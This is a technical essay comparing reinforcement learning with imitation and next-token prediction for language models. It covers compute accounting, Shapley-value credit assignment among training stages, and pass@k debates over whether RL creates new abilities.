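$$\nabla_\theta J = p\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\middle|\;R(x,y)=1\right]$$

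The expected RL update is the success rate times the update that imitation would make if its demonstrations were the model's own correct answers. This ignores the division by length in the imitation formula.

In the pizza problem, two of eight attempts were correct. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the changes that would make those two attempts more likely. RL without a baseline averages over all eight attempts, which gives $(g_1+g_2)/8$. Imitation uses only the two correct attempts as demonstrations, which gives $(g_1+g_2)/2$. The RL update is therefore the imitation update multiplied by the success rate, which is one quarter.

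The factor $p$ only changes the size of the step on a single task, but across many tasks it also changes which ones the model learns most from. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that imitating successes follows the gradient of $\log p$, whereas standard RL follows the gradient of $p$. A rise in $p$ from 1% to 2% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 100% when measured by $\log p$, but only a fiftieth as much when measured by $p$.

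Common RL algorithms fall between the two. GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, divides the rewards in each group of rollouts by their standard deviation, which raises the weight of tasks with very low or very high success rates. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO approximately maximises $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. The formulas imply these weights on the imitation update for a hard task and a medium one:

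| Success rate | RL without rescaling | GRPO | Imitation with equally many successes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weight at 50% relative to 1% | 50 | 10 | 1 |

The effect in the last column is weaker when the number of rollouts is limited. If M succeeds 1% of the time, a group of 64 rollouts has only a 47% chance of containing at least one success. The other groups contain nothing to imitate, so the average weight on the hard task drops from 1 to 0.47.

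### Methods that filter and imitate

Rejection sampling uses this link directly. A model writes several answers to each task, a checker discards the wrong ones, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the rest. If the developer keeps every correct answer, easy tasks supply more examples and the weighting matches that of RL without rescaling. If the developer keeps the same number of correct answers for each task, the weighting matches the last column of the table.

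Expert iteration repeats the process, using the improved model to generate the next set of answers. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) includes STaR and ReST in this category and describes such methods as fine-tuning with the negative examples removed. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) classifies the same approach as supervised fine-tuning, alongside distillation from stronger models.

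*CUA-Master* (2026) describes a current example, a model that operates a computer. Each round adds newly verified attempts to the training set, then restarts fine-tuning from the same base checkpoint to stop the model from drifting. The developers then switch to RL to get past a plateau. Because each round restarts from the base checkpoint, the earlier fine-tuned models contribute only their data to the final one, and their compute is as easy to miss as that of Microsoft AI's specialist models.

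The choice of label can also lead a developer to undercount compute within a single round. Suppose M's developer replaced RL with rejection sampling, using the same $6.4 \times 10^{11}$ tokens of rollouts, and a quarter of those tokens belonged to correct answers. Generating all the rollouts would take $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, and fine-tuning on the correct ones would take $9.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. A developer who recorded only the fine-tuning would miss more than half of the compute.

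The demonstrations can also be successes that a different model wrote. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that imitating such data still raises a lower bound on the RL objective. If $\mu$ is the model that wrote the data, then

$$J(\theta) \ge \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[R(x,y)\left(1+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

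This follows from the inequality $u \ge 1+\log u$, where $u$ is the ratio of the two probabilities. Training changes only the term $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[R\log\pi_\theta]$, which is the imitation objective on successful samples from $\mu$.

Suppose $\mu$ succeeds 25% of the time and the new model starts as a copy of it. If training doubles the probability of every correct answer, the new model succeeds 50% of the time and the bound is 42%. If training quadruples those probabilities, the new model succeeds 100% of the time but the bound is only 60%. The equivalence in the paper's title is close at the start of training and becomes looser as the new model diverges from the one that generated the data.

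Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by giving more weight to demonstrations that the new model has become more likely to write, and they report 66.7% on the 2024 AIME competition. In another group's tests, however, reported in *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), the weighted version averaged only 31.9% on mathematics benchmarks, against 30.3% for plain fine-tuning, and did worse than plain fine-tuning with some models.

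Conversely, ordinary imitation can be treated as RL. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) explains that a demonstration then acts as a reward for writing exactly that answer, equal to one divided by the model's current probability of writing it. If the model would write the answer once in a million attempts, the reward is a million. Imitation therefore learns at full strength from an answer that RL would almost never find.

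These enormous rewards can make training unstable. Dynamic fine-tuning cancels them by multiplying each example's weight by the probability the model assigns to that example. In experiments with 10,000 training examples, this greatly improved results in mathematics but worsened them in medicine.

| Test, with base model | Before fine-tuning | Plain fine-tuning | Dynamic fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
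| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 16.7% | 27.8% |
| Medicine, LLaMA-2-7B | 31.4% | 33.4% | 29.2% |

A plausible explanation is that the model could already produce much of the mathematical reasoning, while the medical examples contained facts it would rarely have written by itself. The two tests used different base models, so this isn't a clean comparison. Dynamic fine-tuning overtook plain fine-tuning with 100,000 medical examples, so it doesn't always do worse on medical data.

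### What failures and fresh samples add

In RL on fresh samples, wrong answers add nothing in expectation. A model's probabilities sum to one, so making failures less likely makes successes more likely, and the average updates from the two point in the same direction. Subtracting the average reward as a baseline reduces noise without changing the expected update.

Failures matter in real training, which uses a limited number of samples. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen models on mathematics using only successes or only failures. Training only on successes raised accuracy with one attempt but lowered the chance of at least one correct answer in many attempts. Training only on failures improved results at every number of attempts up to 256, and often matched or beat standard RL.

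This is probably because rewarding one sampled answer takes probability away from all the others, including correct ones the model didn't write, while penalising a wrong answer spreads its probability over all the others. Wrong answers can also be very informative per example. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports a critical phase of training in which an additional negative example improved accuracy ten times as much as an additional positive one.

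Le Roux and colleagues show, however, that repeatedly penalising a fixed wrong answer from old data eventually damages the model. Training can always improve the objective by lowering that answer's probability further, from one in a thousand to one in a million and so on. Fresh sampling prevents this because a model almost never writes an answer that has become so unlikely. Their method imitates successes at full strength and reduces the penalty on a failure as it becomes less likely. With Llama 3 8B on school mathematics, the method kept improving the model on old data after the usual RL updates had stopped helping or had started to do harm.

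Even training a model on its own answers can make it worse if the model has changed since producing them. In *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered answers. The expected update should have been zero, since the model already matched the data, but its ability to follow instructions declined at every practical learning rate. The paper suggests that each batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so the first updates change the model, and the remaining answers no longer quite match what it would produce.

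The equivalence does not explain why RL should ever outperform imitation on the same information. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2026) found most support for the explanation that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. When it is, a model can learn a simple verifier from relatively little data. RL then has to consider only the ways of answering that are optimal for some simple verifier, which is a smaller search than finding a good way of answering directly from the data.

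### Rewards for predicting ordinary text

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel calls imitation a form of RL in which each episode is one token long. The model guesses the next token and receives a reward based on how well it predicted the real one. The derivation shows that if the model sampled a single token and earned 1 for a match, the expected update would be the cross-entropy update times the probability of the correct token. That factor is 0.44 for the word "all" in the first section's example. If the correct token had a probability of 0.1%, the model would need about a thousand guesses to find it once, whereas cross-entropy training supplies it.

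Rewarding prediction therefore makes sense only if the model does something useful before it predicts. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) has the model write out its reasoning about what comes next, then make a prediction. The reward is 1 if the prediction matches the text and 0 otherwise, so any text can be used for RL without further labels.

Dong and colleagues started from a 14-billion-parameter model that already imitated DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and used 4,428 competition problems with their solutions. They first used a smaller model to filter out the tokens that were easy to predict. The main run had 1,000 training steps, with eight attempts at each prediction.

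| Model and method | Accuracy on the hardest tokens |
|---|---|
| Starting model, predicting directly | 20.4% |
| Starting model, reasoning first | 1.4% |
| After reinforcement pre-training, reasoning first | 23.8% |

After further RL on problems with checkable answers, the new model scored 58.3%, compared with 52.7% for the starting model after the same RL. Ordinary next-token training on the same text reduced the starting model's score from 51.2% to 10.7%, and RL then raised it only to 13%. The two methods therefore had very different effects when used on the same text, though the drop may be due more to a poor fit between the text and the model's reasoning style than to prediction in general.

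The result is narrower than the name suggests, because the text was all competition mathematics and the model could already reason. The method also takes much more compute than ordinary prediction, which uses $6N$ FLOP per token. If each attempt averages 1,000 tokens, generating and learning from eight attempts at predicting one token takes $64{,}000N$ FLOP. This compute could be classed as pretraining because of its data or as RL because of its objective.

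Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, replace the 0-or-1 reward with a measure of how much the reasoning helped:

$$r = \log p_\theta(w_{t+1}\mid \text{context},\text{thought}) - \log \bar p(w_{t+1}\mid \text{context})$$

Here $\bar p$ is the prediction of a slowly updated copy of the model that doesn't reason first. If a thought raises the probability of the actual next token from 0.25 to 0.5, the reward is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, and the reverse change gives −0.69. The average reward over the text equals the reduction in cross-entropy loss. The objective therefore uses the same measure as pretraining, but the updates change only the probabilities of the thought's tokens, as in RL.

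Applying this to Qwen3-1.7B-Base raised its average on a set of mathematics and science benchmarks from 30.3% to 36.0%, while continued pretraining on the same text raised it to 30.9%. Almost all of the advantage came from science, where the averages were 39.7% and 32.0%. In mathematics they were 31.7% and 30.8%. After identical fine-tuning and RL, the overall lead shrank from 5.2 points to 2.6. Generating thoughts takes a lot of compute, so the two methods use different amounts on the same text. Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that the advantage persisted when ordinary pretraining got 35 times as much data to compensate.

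### A teacher that grades the student's own work

On-policy distillation combines RL's fresh samples with a demonstrator's guidance. The student model writes an answer, and a teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to write each of the same tokens. The reward for a token is

$$r_t = \log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05, the reward is −2.3. Ordinary distillation penalises a student for giving low probability to what the teacher writes. Here, the penalty falls on a student that writes what the teacher wouldn't. The student also gets guidance after its own mistakes, in positions that the teacher's answers might never have reached.

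The code for this distillation method is nearly the same as the code for RL. Thinking Machines Lab implemented it by replacing the task reward in an existing RL program with the teacher's scores. The training software Miles (LMSYS, 2026) can set the task reward to zero for pure distillation or add the teacher's scores to ordinary RL. Fu, Huang and colleagues report that the developers of Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 have all described using this method or a similar one.

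On-policy distillation can also take much less compute than RL. The Qwen team started from a model that had already imitated a teacher and scored 55% on AIME 2024. RL raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. Thinking Machines Lab used on-policy distillation to raise a different student from 60% to 70%. It extrapolated from smaller datasets to estimate that continued imitation would have needed 9 times as much compute if the teacher's answers already existed, and 30 times as much if they had to be generated.

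None of these figures includes the teacher's training, which can take far more compute than training the student. In another of the laboratory's experiments, researchers trained a model with RL for 70 steps, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy caught up in fewer than ten steps, with 50 to 100 times less compute, because RL had already found a good strategy for it to imitate.

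### RL compute that returns as text

Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes RL as a way of generating data. A developer uses compute to generate many attempts, a checker picks out the good ones, and the model learns to predict them much as it predicts web text. For rewards of 0 and 1, the derivation supports this description, although it leaves out what failures and fresh samples contribute in practice. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel adds that the model needs both a checker and an environment where it can repeat a task many times, such as a copy of a code repository but not a live shopping site.

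Once RL has produced correct solutions, a developer can train other models on them. Thinking Machines Lab used 400,000 examples for its initial imitation stage, and these contained reasoning by QwQ-32B, a model that Alibaba had trained with RL. The forum post *Pre-training vs Reinforcement Learning* suggests making models safer by editing successful RL rollouts, adding them to the pretraining data and pretraining again. The post isn't evidence that any company does this, but if one did, RL compute could end up in the prediction row.

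Suppose M's successor has the same size and trains on the same amount of text. M's RL stage produced $1.6 \times 10^{11}$ tokens of correct solutions, again assuming that a quarter of the rollout tokens came from successful attempts. These would make up 1.6% of the successor's pretraining data. Training on them would take $9.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, but producing them took M's whole RL stage, or $5.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The successor's compute budget would include only the $9.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, counted as pretraining.

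The recycled solutions would also distort the compute-equivalent gain. M's score rose from 60 to 75 during RL, which gave a gain of 32. If the successor scored 70 after pretraining and 76 after its own RL, the same reference curve would give that RL stage a gain of only 4. Pretraining would appear ten times as efficient as before, because the base model had already learned from M's RL.

### Three labels in place of one

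Imitation, self-supervised prediction and RL all raise or lower the probability of some text by some weight. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives this common form for fine-tuning and for a version of RL that keeps the model close to its starting point. To describe one of these methods, we therefore have to specify where the text and the weight come from.

Thinking Machines Lab classifies post-training methods by whether the student writes the samples and whether feedback comes for every token. Covering pretraining and recycled data as well takes three labels. One is who produced the data, meaning the original text or the tasks. Another is the signal that decides what to make more likely. The last is whose samples the model trains on, meaning who wrote the tokens whose probabilities change. Eight common methods then look like this:

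| Method | Who produced the data | Signal | Whose samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on web text | Mostly people | The actual next token | The writers' |
| Fine-tuning on human demonstrations | People | The actual next token | The demonstrators' |
| Distillation from a teacher's answers | Another model | The actual next token | The teacher's |
| Rejection sampling and expert iteration | People or models, who set the tasks | The next token, in answers that pass a check | The model's own, from an earlier version |
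| RL with verifiable rewards | People or models, who set the tasks | A score for the whole answer | The model's own, mostly fresh |
| On-policy distillation | People or models, who write the prompts | The teacher's probability for each token | The model's own, fresh |
| Reinforcement pre-training and RLP | Mostly people | Success or improvement in predicting text | The model's own reasoning, fresh |
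| Pretraining on recycled RL solutions | An earlier model | The next token, in answers that passed a check | The earlier model's |

Some closely related training methods have names that suggest they are different. Pretraining on recycled solutions has more in common with distillation than with pretraining on web text, and reinforcement pre-training resembles RL in everything except its data.

The last column shows where a count of effective compute is likely to omit operations. A count of the training run normally includes fresh samples, because the model generates them during that run. Samples from a teacher or an earlier version of the model were generated beforehand, so the compute used to produce them has to be added separately. The data column matters for the reference recipe because, if the recipe's text includes solutions from a model trained with RL, its scaling curve no longer shows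 what prediction of human writing could have achieved. The pretraining compute needed to match a new model will then look smaller.

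## How can credit be divided among objectives that depend on one another?

Even after a developer has correctly counted every operation, the question "how much of M's ability came from RL?" has no single answer. RL requires a model that already succeeds sometimes, so the points M gained during RL depended on both pretraining and RL. Those points can be credited to one stage or split by some rule, but no experiment can establish which rule is correct.

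### Four questions about the same model

Suppose M's developer trains a version of M with every combination of prediction (P), imitation (I) and RL (R), keeping the stages in their usual order, and scores each version on the index where M reached 75.

| Stages included | None | P | I | R | P+I | P+R | I+R | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 12 | 75 |

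People who ask about RL's contribution usually want to know how many points M would lose without it. Removing RL lowers the score from 75 to 60, a loss of 15. Removing imitation also loses 15, and removing pretraining loses 63. These losses add up to 93, more than M's score, because points that need two stages are counted in both stages' losses.

One can also credit each stage with what it would add if it came first. RL would add 0 points, imitation 10 and pretraining 50. These total 60, so this method leaves the 15 points that come from combining stages uncredited.

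The Shapley value averages a stage's contribution over every order in which the stages could be added, which means six orders for three stages. These orders are used only to calculate credit. In any version that includes both pretraining and RL, pretraining still runs first.

| Order of joining | Added by P | Added by I | Added by R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, I, R | 50 | 10 | 15 |
| P, R, I | 50 | 15 | 10 |
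| I, P, R | 50 | 10 | 15 |
| I, R, P | 63 | 10 | 2 |
| R, P, I | 60 | 15 | 0 |
| R, I, P | 63 | 12 | 0 |
| Average | 56 | 12 | 7 |

In the fourth row, for example, imitation alone scores 10, adding RL brings the score to 12, and adding pretraining brings it to 75. The general formula groups the orders by which stages have already joined:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

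$N$ is the set of all $n$ stages and $v(S)$ is the score with only the stages in $S$. For RL this gives $\tfrac13(0)+\tfrac16(10)+\tfrac16(2)+\tfrac13(15)=7$.

Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 for dividing what a coalition earns. As *Compositional RL* (2026) explains, it is the only rule under which the shares add up to the total, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member that never changes the result gets nothing, and a member's share of two combined games is the sum of its shares in each.

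Together, these seemingly mild conditions amount to splitting joint gains equally. Of M's 75 points, pretraining alone adds 50 and imitation alone adds 10. Pretraining and RL add another 10 only when both are present, imitation and RL together add another 2, and the last 3 require all three stages. RL's share is half of the 10, half of the 2 and a third of the 3, for a total of 7, all from points it couldn't have added alone. One could reasonably object that pretraining deserves more than half of the joint 10, since RL can't start without it. Calculating the Shapley value doesn't resolve that objection, because the equal split is built into the rule.

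Credit shares don't show where the developer should add compute next. RL has the smallest Shapley share of the three stages, but with the slopes assumed earlier for M's current budgets, another $10^{22}$ FLOP of RL would add about 0.042 points. That is about six times the gain from the same amount of pretraining, which would add about 0.007.

| Question | P | I | R | When the answer is useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
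| What would M lose without the stage? | 63 | 15 | 15 | Deciding whether to keep a stage |
| What would the stage add if it came first? | 50 | 10 | 0 | Finding out whether a stage works alone |
| What does it add on average over all orders? | 56 | 12 | 7 | Dividing a fixed total |
| What would $10^{22}$ more FLOP add now? | 0.007 | Not specified | 0.042 | Deciding where to put more compute |

### The scale changes the shares

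Shapley shares also depend on the units of the score. On M's reference curve, 60 points correspond to $6\times10^{24}$ FLOP and every 10 points multiply effective compute by ten, so M's 75 points correspond to $1.9\times10^{26}$ FLOP. Dividing those FLOP instead of the points gives very different shares.

| What the rule divides | P | I | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index points | 75% | 16% | 9% |
| Effective compute in FLOP | 34% | 33% | 33% |

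About 94% of the FLOP appear only when all three stages are present, because the last 15 points multiply effective compute by 32. The rule splits that 94% equally among the stages. Dividing points works better than dividing FLOP, because gains in compute multiply and points follow the logarithm of effective compute. RL's 7 points are equivalent to a factor of 5, whereas adding RL last multiplies effective compute by 32.

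With real data, too, the division of credit depends on the scale used. Ho and colleagues combined their 22,000-fold efficiency gain with a roughly million-fold growth in physical compute since 2014. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for 58% of the total. They also calculated Shapley values for the fall in predicted perplexity between pairs of models. Between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3, larger models and datasets got 81% of the credit and better algorithms got 19%. The periods differ a little, but the choice of scale probably explains most of the gap between 58% and 81%.

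They borrowed the approach from *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), which gave algorithms between 25% and 70% of the credit for most improvements in image classifiers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) uses a similar method to divide the variation in 793 models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge and reasoning test, among scale, shared algorithmic progress and differences between companies. These studies fit a statistical model to existing systems, so the systems don't need to be retrained, but errors in the statistical model distort the shares.

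### What an ablation has to specify

An ablation removes part of a system and measures what happens. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define the effect of a training stage $S$ this way:

$$\tau_S = \gamma(\theta_{\text{final}}) - \gamma(\theta_{\text{final}}^{\text{without }S})$$

Here $\gamma$ is the performance measure and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. The second term comes from retraining the model without the stage, so that the next stage starts from the checkpoint where the skipped one would have begun.

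Three stages require eight versions of M, one of them untrained. The four versions with pretraining can share a single pretraining run, so the developer would need one pretraining run, two imitation runs and four RL runs, which together would take about 24% more compute than training M did. But the number of versions doubles with each additional stage, so a pipeline of ten stages has 1,024. Random variation between runs is also a problem, because RL's share depends partly on differences as small as 2 points.

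The bigger difficulty is that M's developer tuned each stage to work with the others. The RL tasks, for instance, suit the success rate of a model that has already imitated demonstrations. A developer who planned to skip imitation would choose easier tasks and perhaps train for longer. If this raised the score of P+R from 60 to 66, the loss from removing imitation would fall from 15 points to 9, and the Shapley shares would become 57, 10 and 8. The 15-point loss describes the recipe M's developer used, while the 9-point loss is closer to what imitation is worth in general.

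Removing a stage also frees its compute. If M's developer moved the RL compute into pretraining, the index would rise by only about a third of a point, so RL's contribution would hardly change. But if a model's RL used as much compute as its pretraining, moving it all would double pretraining compute and add 3 points on the same curve, so a 15-point drop from removing RL would shrink to 12. Moving compute the other way makes little sense, because no developer could usefully use all of M's pretraining compute on a billion tokens of demonstrations.

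Hybrid methods may have no separate stage to remove. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with one loss throughout. They mixed worked solutions with ordinary text in the last part of pretraining, then trained on both alongside the model's own successful answers. One could still leave out a source of data, but that would either give the others a larger share of each batch or shorten training. The mixed runs also reached higher accuracy than staged runs with the same total compute, an improvement that comes from the timing of the data and can't be credited to any single source.

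### Cheaper approximations

Using tiny models is one way to make a full set of ablations practical. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of synthetic arithmetic problems. Each problem had an underlying structure and a setting, such as a zoo or a school, and they controlled how much of the pretraining data used each setting. When a setting made up 0% or 0.1% of that data, RL failed to transfer the model's skills to it. When it made up 1% and appeared only in the simplest problems, RL produced large gains on much harder ones. A removal test would give the same RL recipe almost no credit in the first case and a great deal in the second.

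They also varied how they split a fixed budget between RL and mid-training, which continued next-token prediction on harder problems. On problems slightly beyond the pretraining range, mid-training with a little RL did best. On the hardest problems, putting most of the budget into RL worked better. So even this small, clean experiment gives no general ranking of the two stages. Its results may also not hold for large models, since the value of RL seems to change with scale.

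Comparing checkpoints along one training run requires no extra training. For M, the scores after each stage are 50, 60 and 75, which gives pretraining 50 points, imitation 10 and RL 15. These credits add up to the final score, but they reflect only the first of the six orders in the table, and whichever stage comes last gets all the credit for its interactions with the earlier ones.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) uses released checkpoints to find out when models become more susceptible to cues in a prompt that point to a particular answer. Susceptibility rose between preference training and the final RL stage in 12 of 13 tests. Swapping the attention patterns in six middle layers between the two checkpoints transferred most of the difference in susceptibility. This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison because it identifies a mechanism that changed during the RL stage.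 It doesn't show whether RL would have had the same effect on a model with different earlier training.

Training-data attribution assigns credit to individual examples. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) describes how examples can take the place of the stages above, with each subset of the data scored using a model trained on it. *DRIVE* (2026) notes that exact values would require retraining on exponentially many subsets, so it uses a substitute that a developer can calculate during training.

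*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* also offers an estimate that avoids retraining. It tracks how a small change at each training step would have affected the final model, then adds up the effects of the steps in a stage. The estimates correlated well with the results of retraining for a language model that detected toxic comments (0.86 to 0.98, depending on the stage) and less well for a face photograph classifier (0.55 to 0.84). The possible error grows exponentially with the number of steps after the stage, so pretraining is the hardest case. Adding up effects also misses interactions. For example, removing both imitation and RL from M lowers its score by 25 points, but the drops from removing each one alone add up to 30.

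A different shortcut divides the gain from RL among the behaviours that changed. *CO-GRAFT* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) studied models that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. It split the work into reasoning, deciding whether to search, writing the query and giving the final answer. The model from before or after RL could generate the text for each of these four parts, which gave 16 combinations without retraining.

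RL raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on a set of factual questions by 31.6 points. When the RL-trained version took over only the reasoning, accuracy rose by 0.1 points, and when it took over only the search decisions, accuracy fell by 2.5. Yet their Shapley values were 10.3 and 5.8 points, because both helped much more when combined with other changes. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, more lenient marking reduced the final answer's share of the gain from 38% to −5%, so what RL had taught the model about writing the final answer was mostly to use the expected format.

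### Does a small change mean a small contribution?

Credit could also be divided by how much each stage changed the model's weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models from before and after RL and found that only about 5% to 30% of the weights had changed. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero the figure was 14%. Supervised fine-tuning changed 85% to 94% of the weights. By this measure, RL might seem to contribute little.

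Their own experiments are evidence against this. They repeated an RL run, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new model scored 72.2% on a mathematics test, compared with 69.8% for the model from the first run, so changing a small part of the network was enough for the whole gain. They needed the full run first to find out which weights to update. Fine-tuning on a model's own filtered answers also changed few weights, so the effect isn't specific to RL. They attribute it mainly to training on text close to what the model would already write.

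The count also depends heavily on rounding. Developers usually store released weights in BF16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant decimal digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, explain that a weight appears to change only if it moves by roughly 1/256 of its size. A weight of 0.05 would have to move by about 0.0002, which could take around 65 steps in the same direction at a typical RL learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$. About 99% of weights therefore look unchanged after a single step, even though about 99% received a nonzero gradient.

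With 32-bit numbers, the result is the opposite. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) examined one RL run in which only 0.54% of the weights stayed exactly the same after an update. Rounding is only part of the explanation, though. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) allowed for the number format and still found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after RL, against 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. But the share of weights that change can go from a few percent to nearly all when the number format changes, which makes it a poor basis for dividing credit.

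Changes in output avoid the rounding problem. The usual measure is the KL divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that RL could match supervised fine-tuning on a new task with a much smaller divergence. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the model forgot about older tasks in a toy problem, and 71% in language models. It is thus a better guide to what a training stage damaged than to what it added. Fine-tuning on answers from an RL-trained model gave the same balance of learning and forgetting as RL, so a small divergence isn't unique to the RL objective.

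Divergence can be a poor measure of contribution, as an invented example shows. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens and is correct only if the model makes the right choice at ten of them. Before RL, the model chooses correctly 80% of the time at each of the ten, so it solves the problem 11% of the time. RL raises the 80% to 98%, which raises the success rate to 82%, with a total divergence of about 3. Suppose instead that imitation teaches the original model a house style. At every token, the model was equally likely to use either of two synonyms, and it now prefers one of them 90% of the time. The total divergence is about 511, but the success rate stays at 11%.

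Real models behave somewhat like the first case. *Sparse but Critical* (Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RL. The next-token probabilities had barely changed at more than 83% of token positions in one version and more than 98% in the other. Replacing a small fraction of the tokens with the RL model's choices as the original model wrote its answers progressively recovered the gain from RL. Putting a similarly small number of the original model's choices into the RL model's answers erased the gain.

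Almost all the tokens in such an answer come from the original model, but a removal test shows that the whole improvement depends on the few that RL changed. Both descriptions are accurate, as with M, whose RL stage added nothing alone and 15 points at the end.

A small change to a model can still be a useful warning that a training stage barely ran. *Many Biases, One Circuit* found no clear effect of RL in a 70-billion-parameter model, but the RL update was tiny, so the paper rightly leaves open whether RL has such an effect at that size.

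## Does RL create abilities or bring out those that prediction supplied?

Dividing M's points among its training stages would be easier if an experiment could show that the base model already had the abilities that appear after RL. Many researchers think they can show this with a simple test, in which they let the base model attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times and see whether it ever succeeds.

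Some researchers argue that RL makes a model more reliable at using abilities it gained in pretraining. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that the lines of reasoning an RL-trained model uses are already among those its base model would sample. On their view, RL makes correct answers more frequent but doesn't add new ones. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that without outside help, ordinary RL can only exploit, preserve or collapse what the base model contains. Pachocki also holds that later training mostly draws out abilities from pretraining.

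The other camp says that RL produces strategies the base model would practically never sample. ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia paper on prolonged reinforcement learning, makes this case and argues that earlier studies stopped training too soon and tested models on subjects that pretraining already covered well. Other researchers hold that RL combines simple skills from pretraining into new ones.

A language model gives every possible text some probability, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*, so the base model contains every correct proof in a trivial sense. The dispute is therefore about how unlikely a solution has to be before the ability counts as absent.

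### The pass@k test

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it within $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Researchers average this over all the problems in a test. Since they don't know $p$, they draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ include a correct one:

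$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The test measures reliability when the model gets one attempt, but with many attempts the score depends mostly on whether $p$ is more than negligible. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Chen Yang, 2026) gives the example of a model that solves a problem 1% of the time, which has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If the model solves it only 0.01% of the time, that chance falls to 2.5%.

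If RL only makes existing successes more frequent, the base model should catch up with the RL-trained model as the number of attempts per problem, $k$, grows, whereas a gap should remain if RL adds abilities. The base model can also overtake the RL-trained model when RL makes some problems almost certain to be solved and others almost impossible, an effect that *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls polarisation.

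### Base models that catch up

Yue and colleagues compared base models with their RL-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The mathematics models were mainly Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, plus Llama 3.1 8B. The RL-trained versions solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version with 128 attempts.

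In Yue and colleagues' own training run, RL raised the share of training problems solved on one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. The team also measured how likely the base model was to write the RL model's answers, and found that those answers resembled the ones the base model already tended to write. That check used only two competition problems, so it is much weaker evidence than the pass@k curves.

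A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by imitating its reasoning, however, stayed well above its base model at every $k$ tested. By this test, imitation adds new abilities when the demonstrator is stronger, but RL does not.

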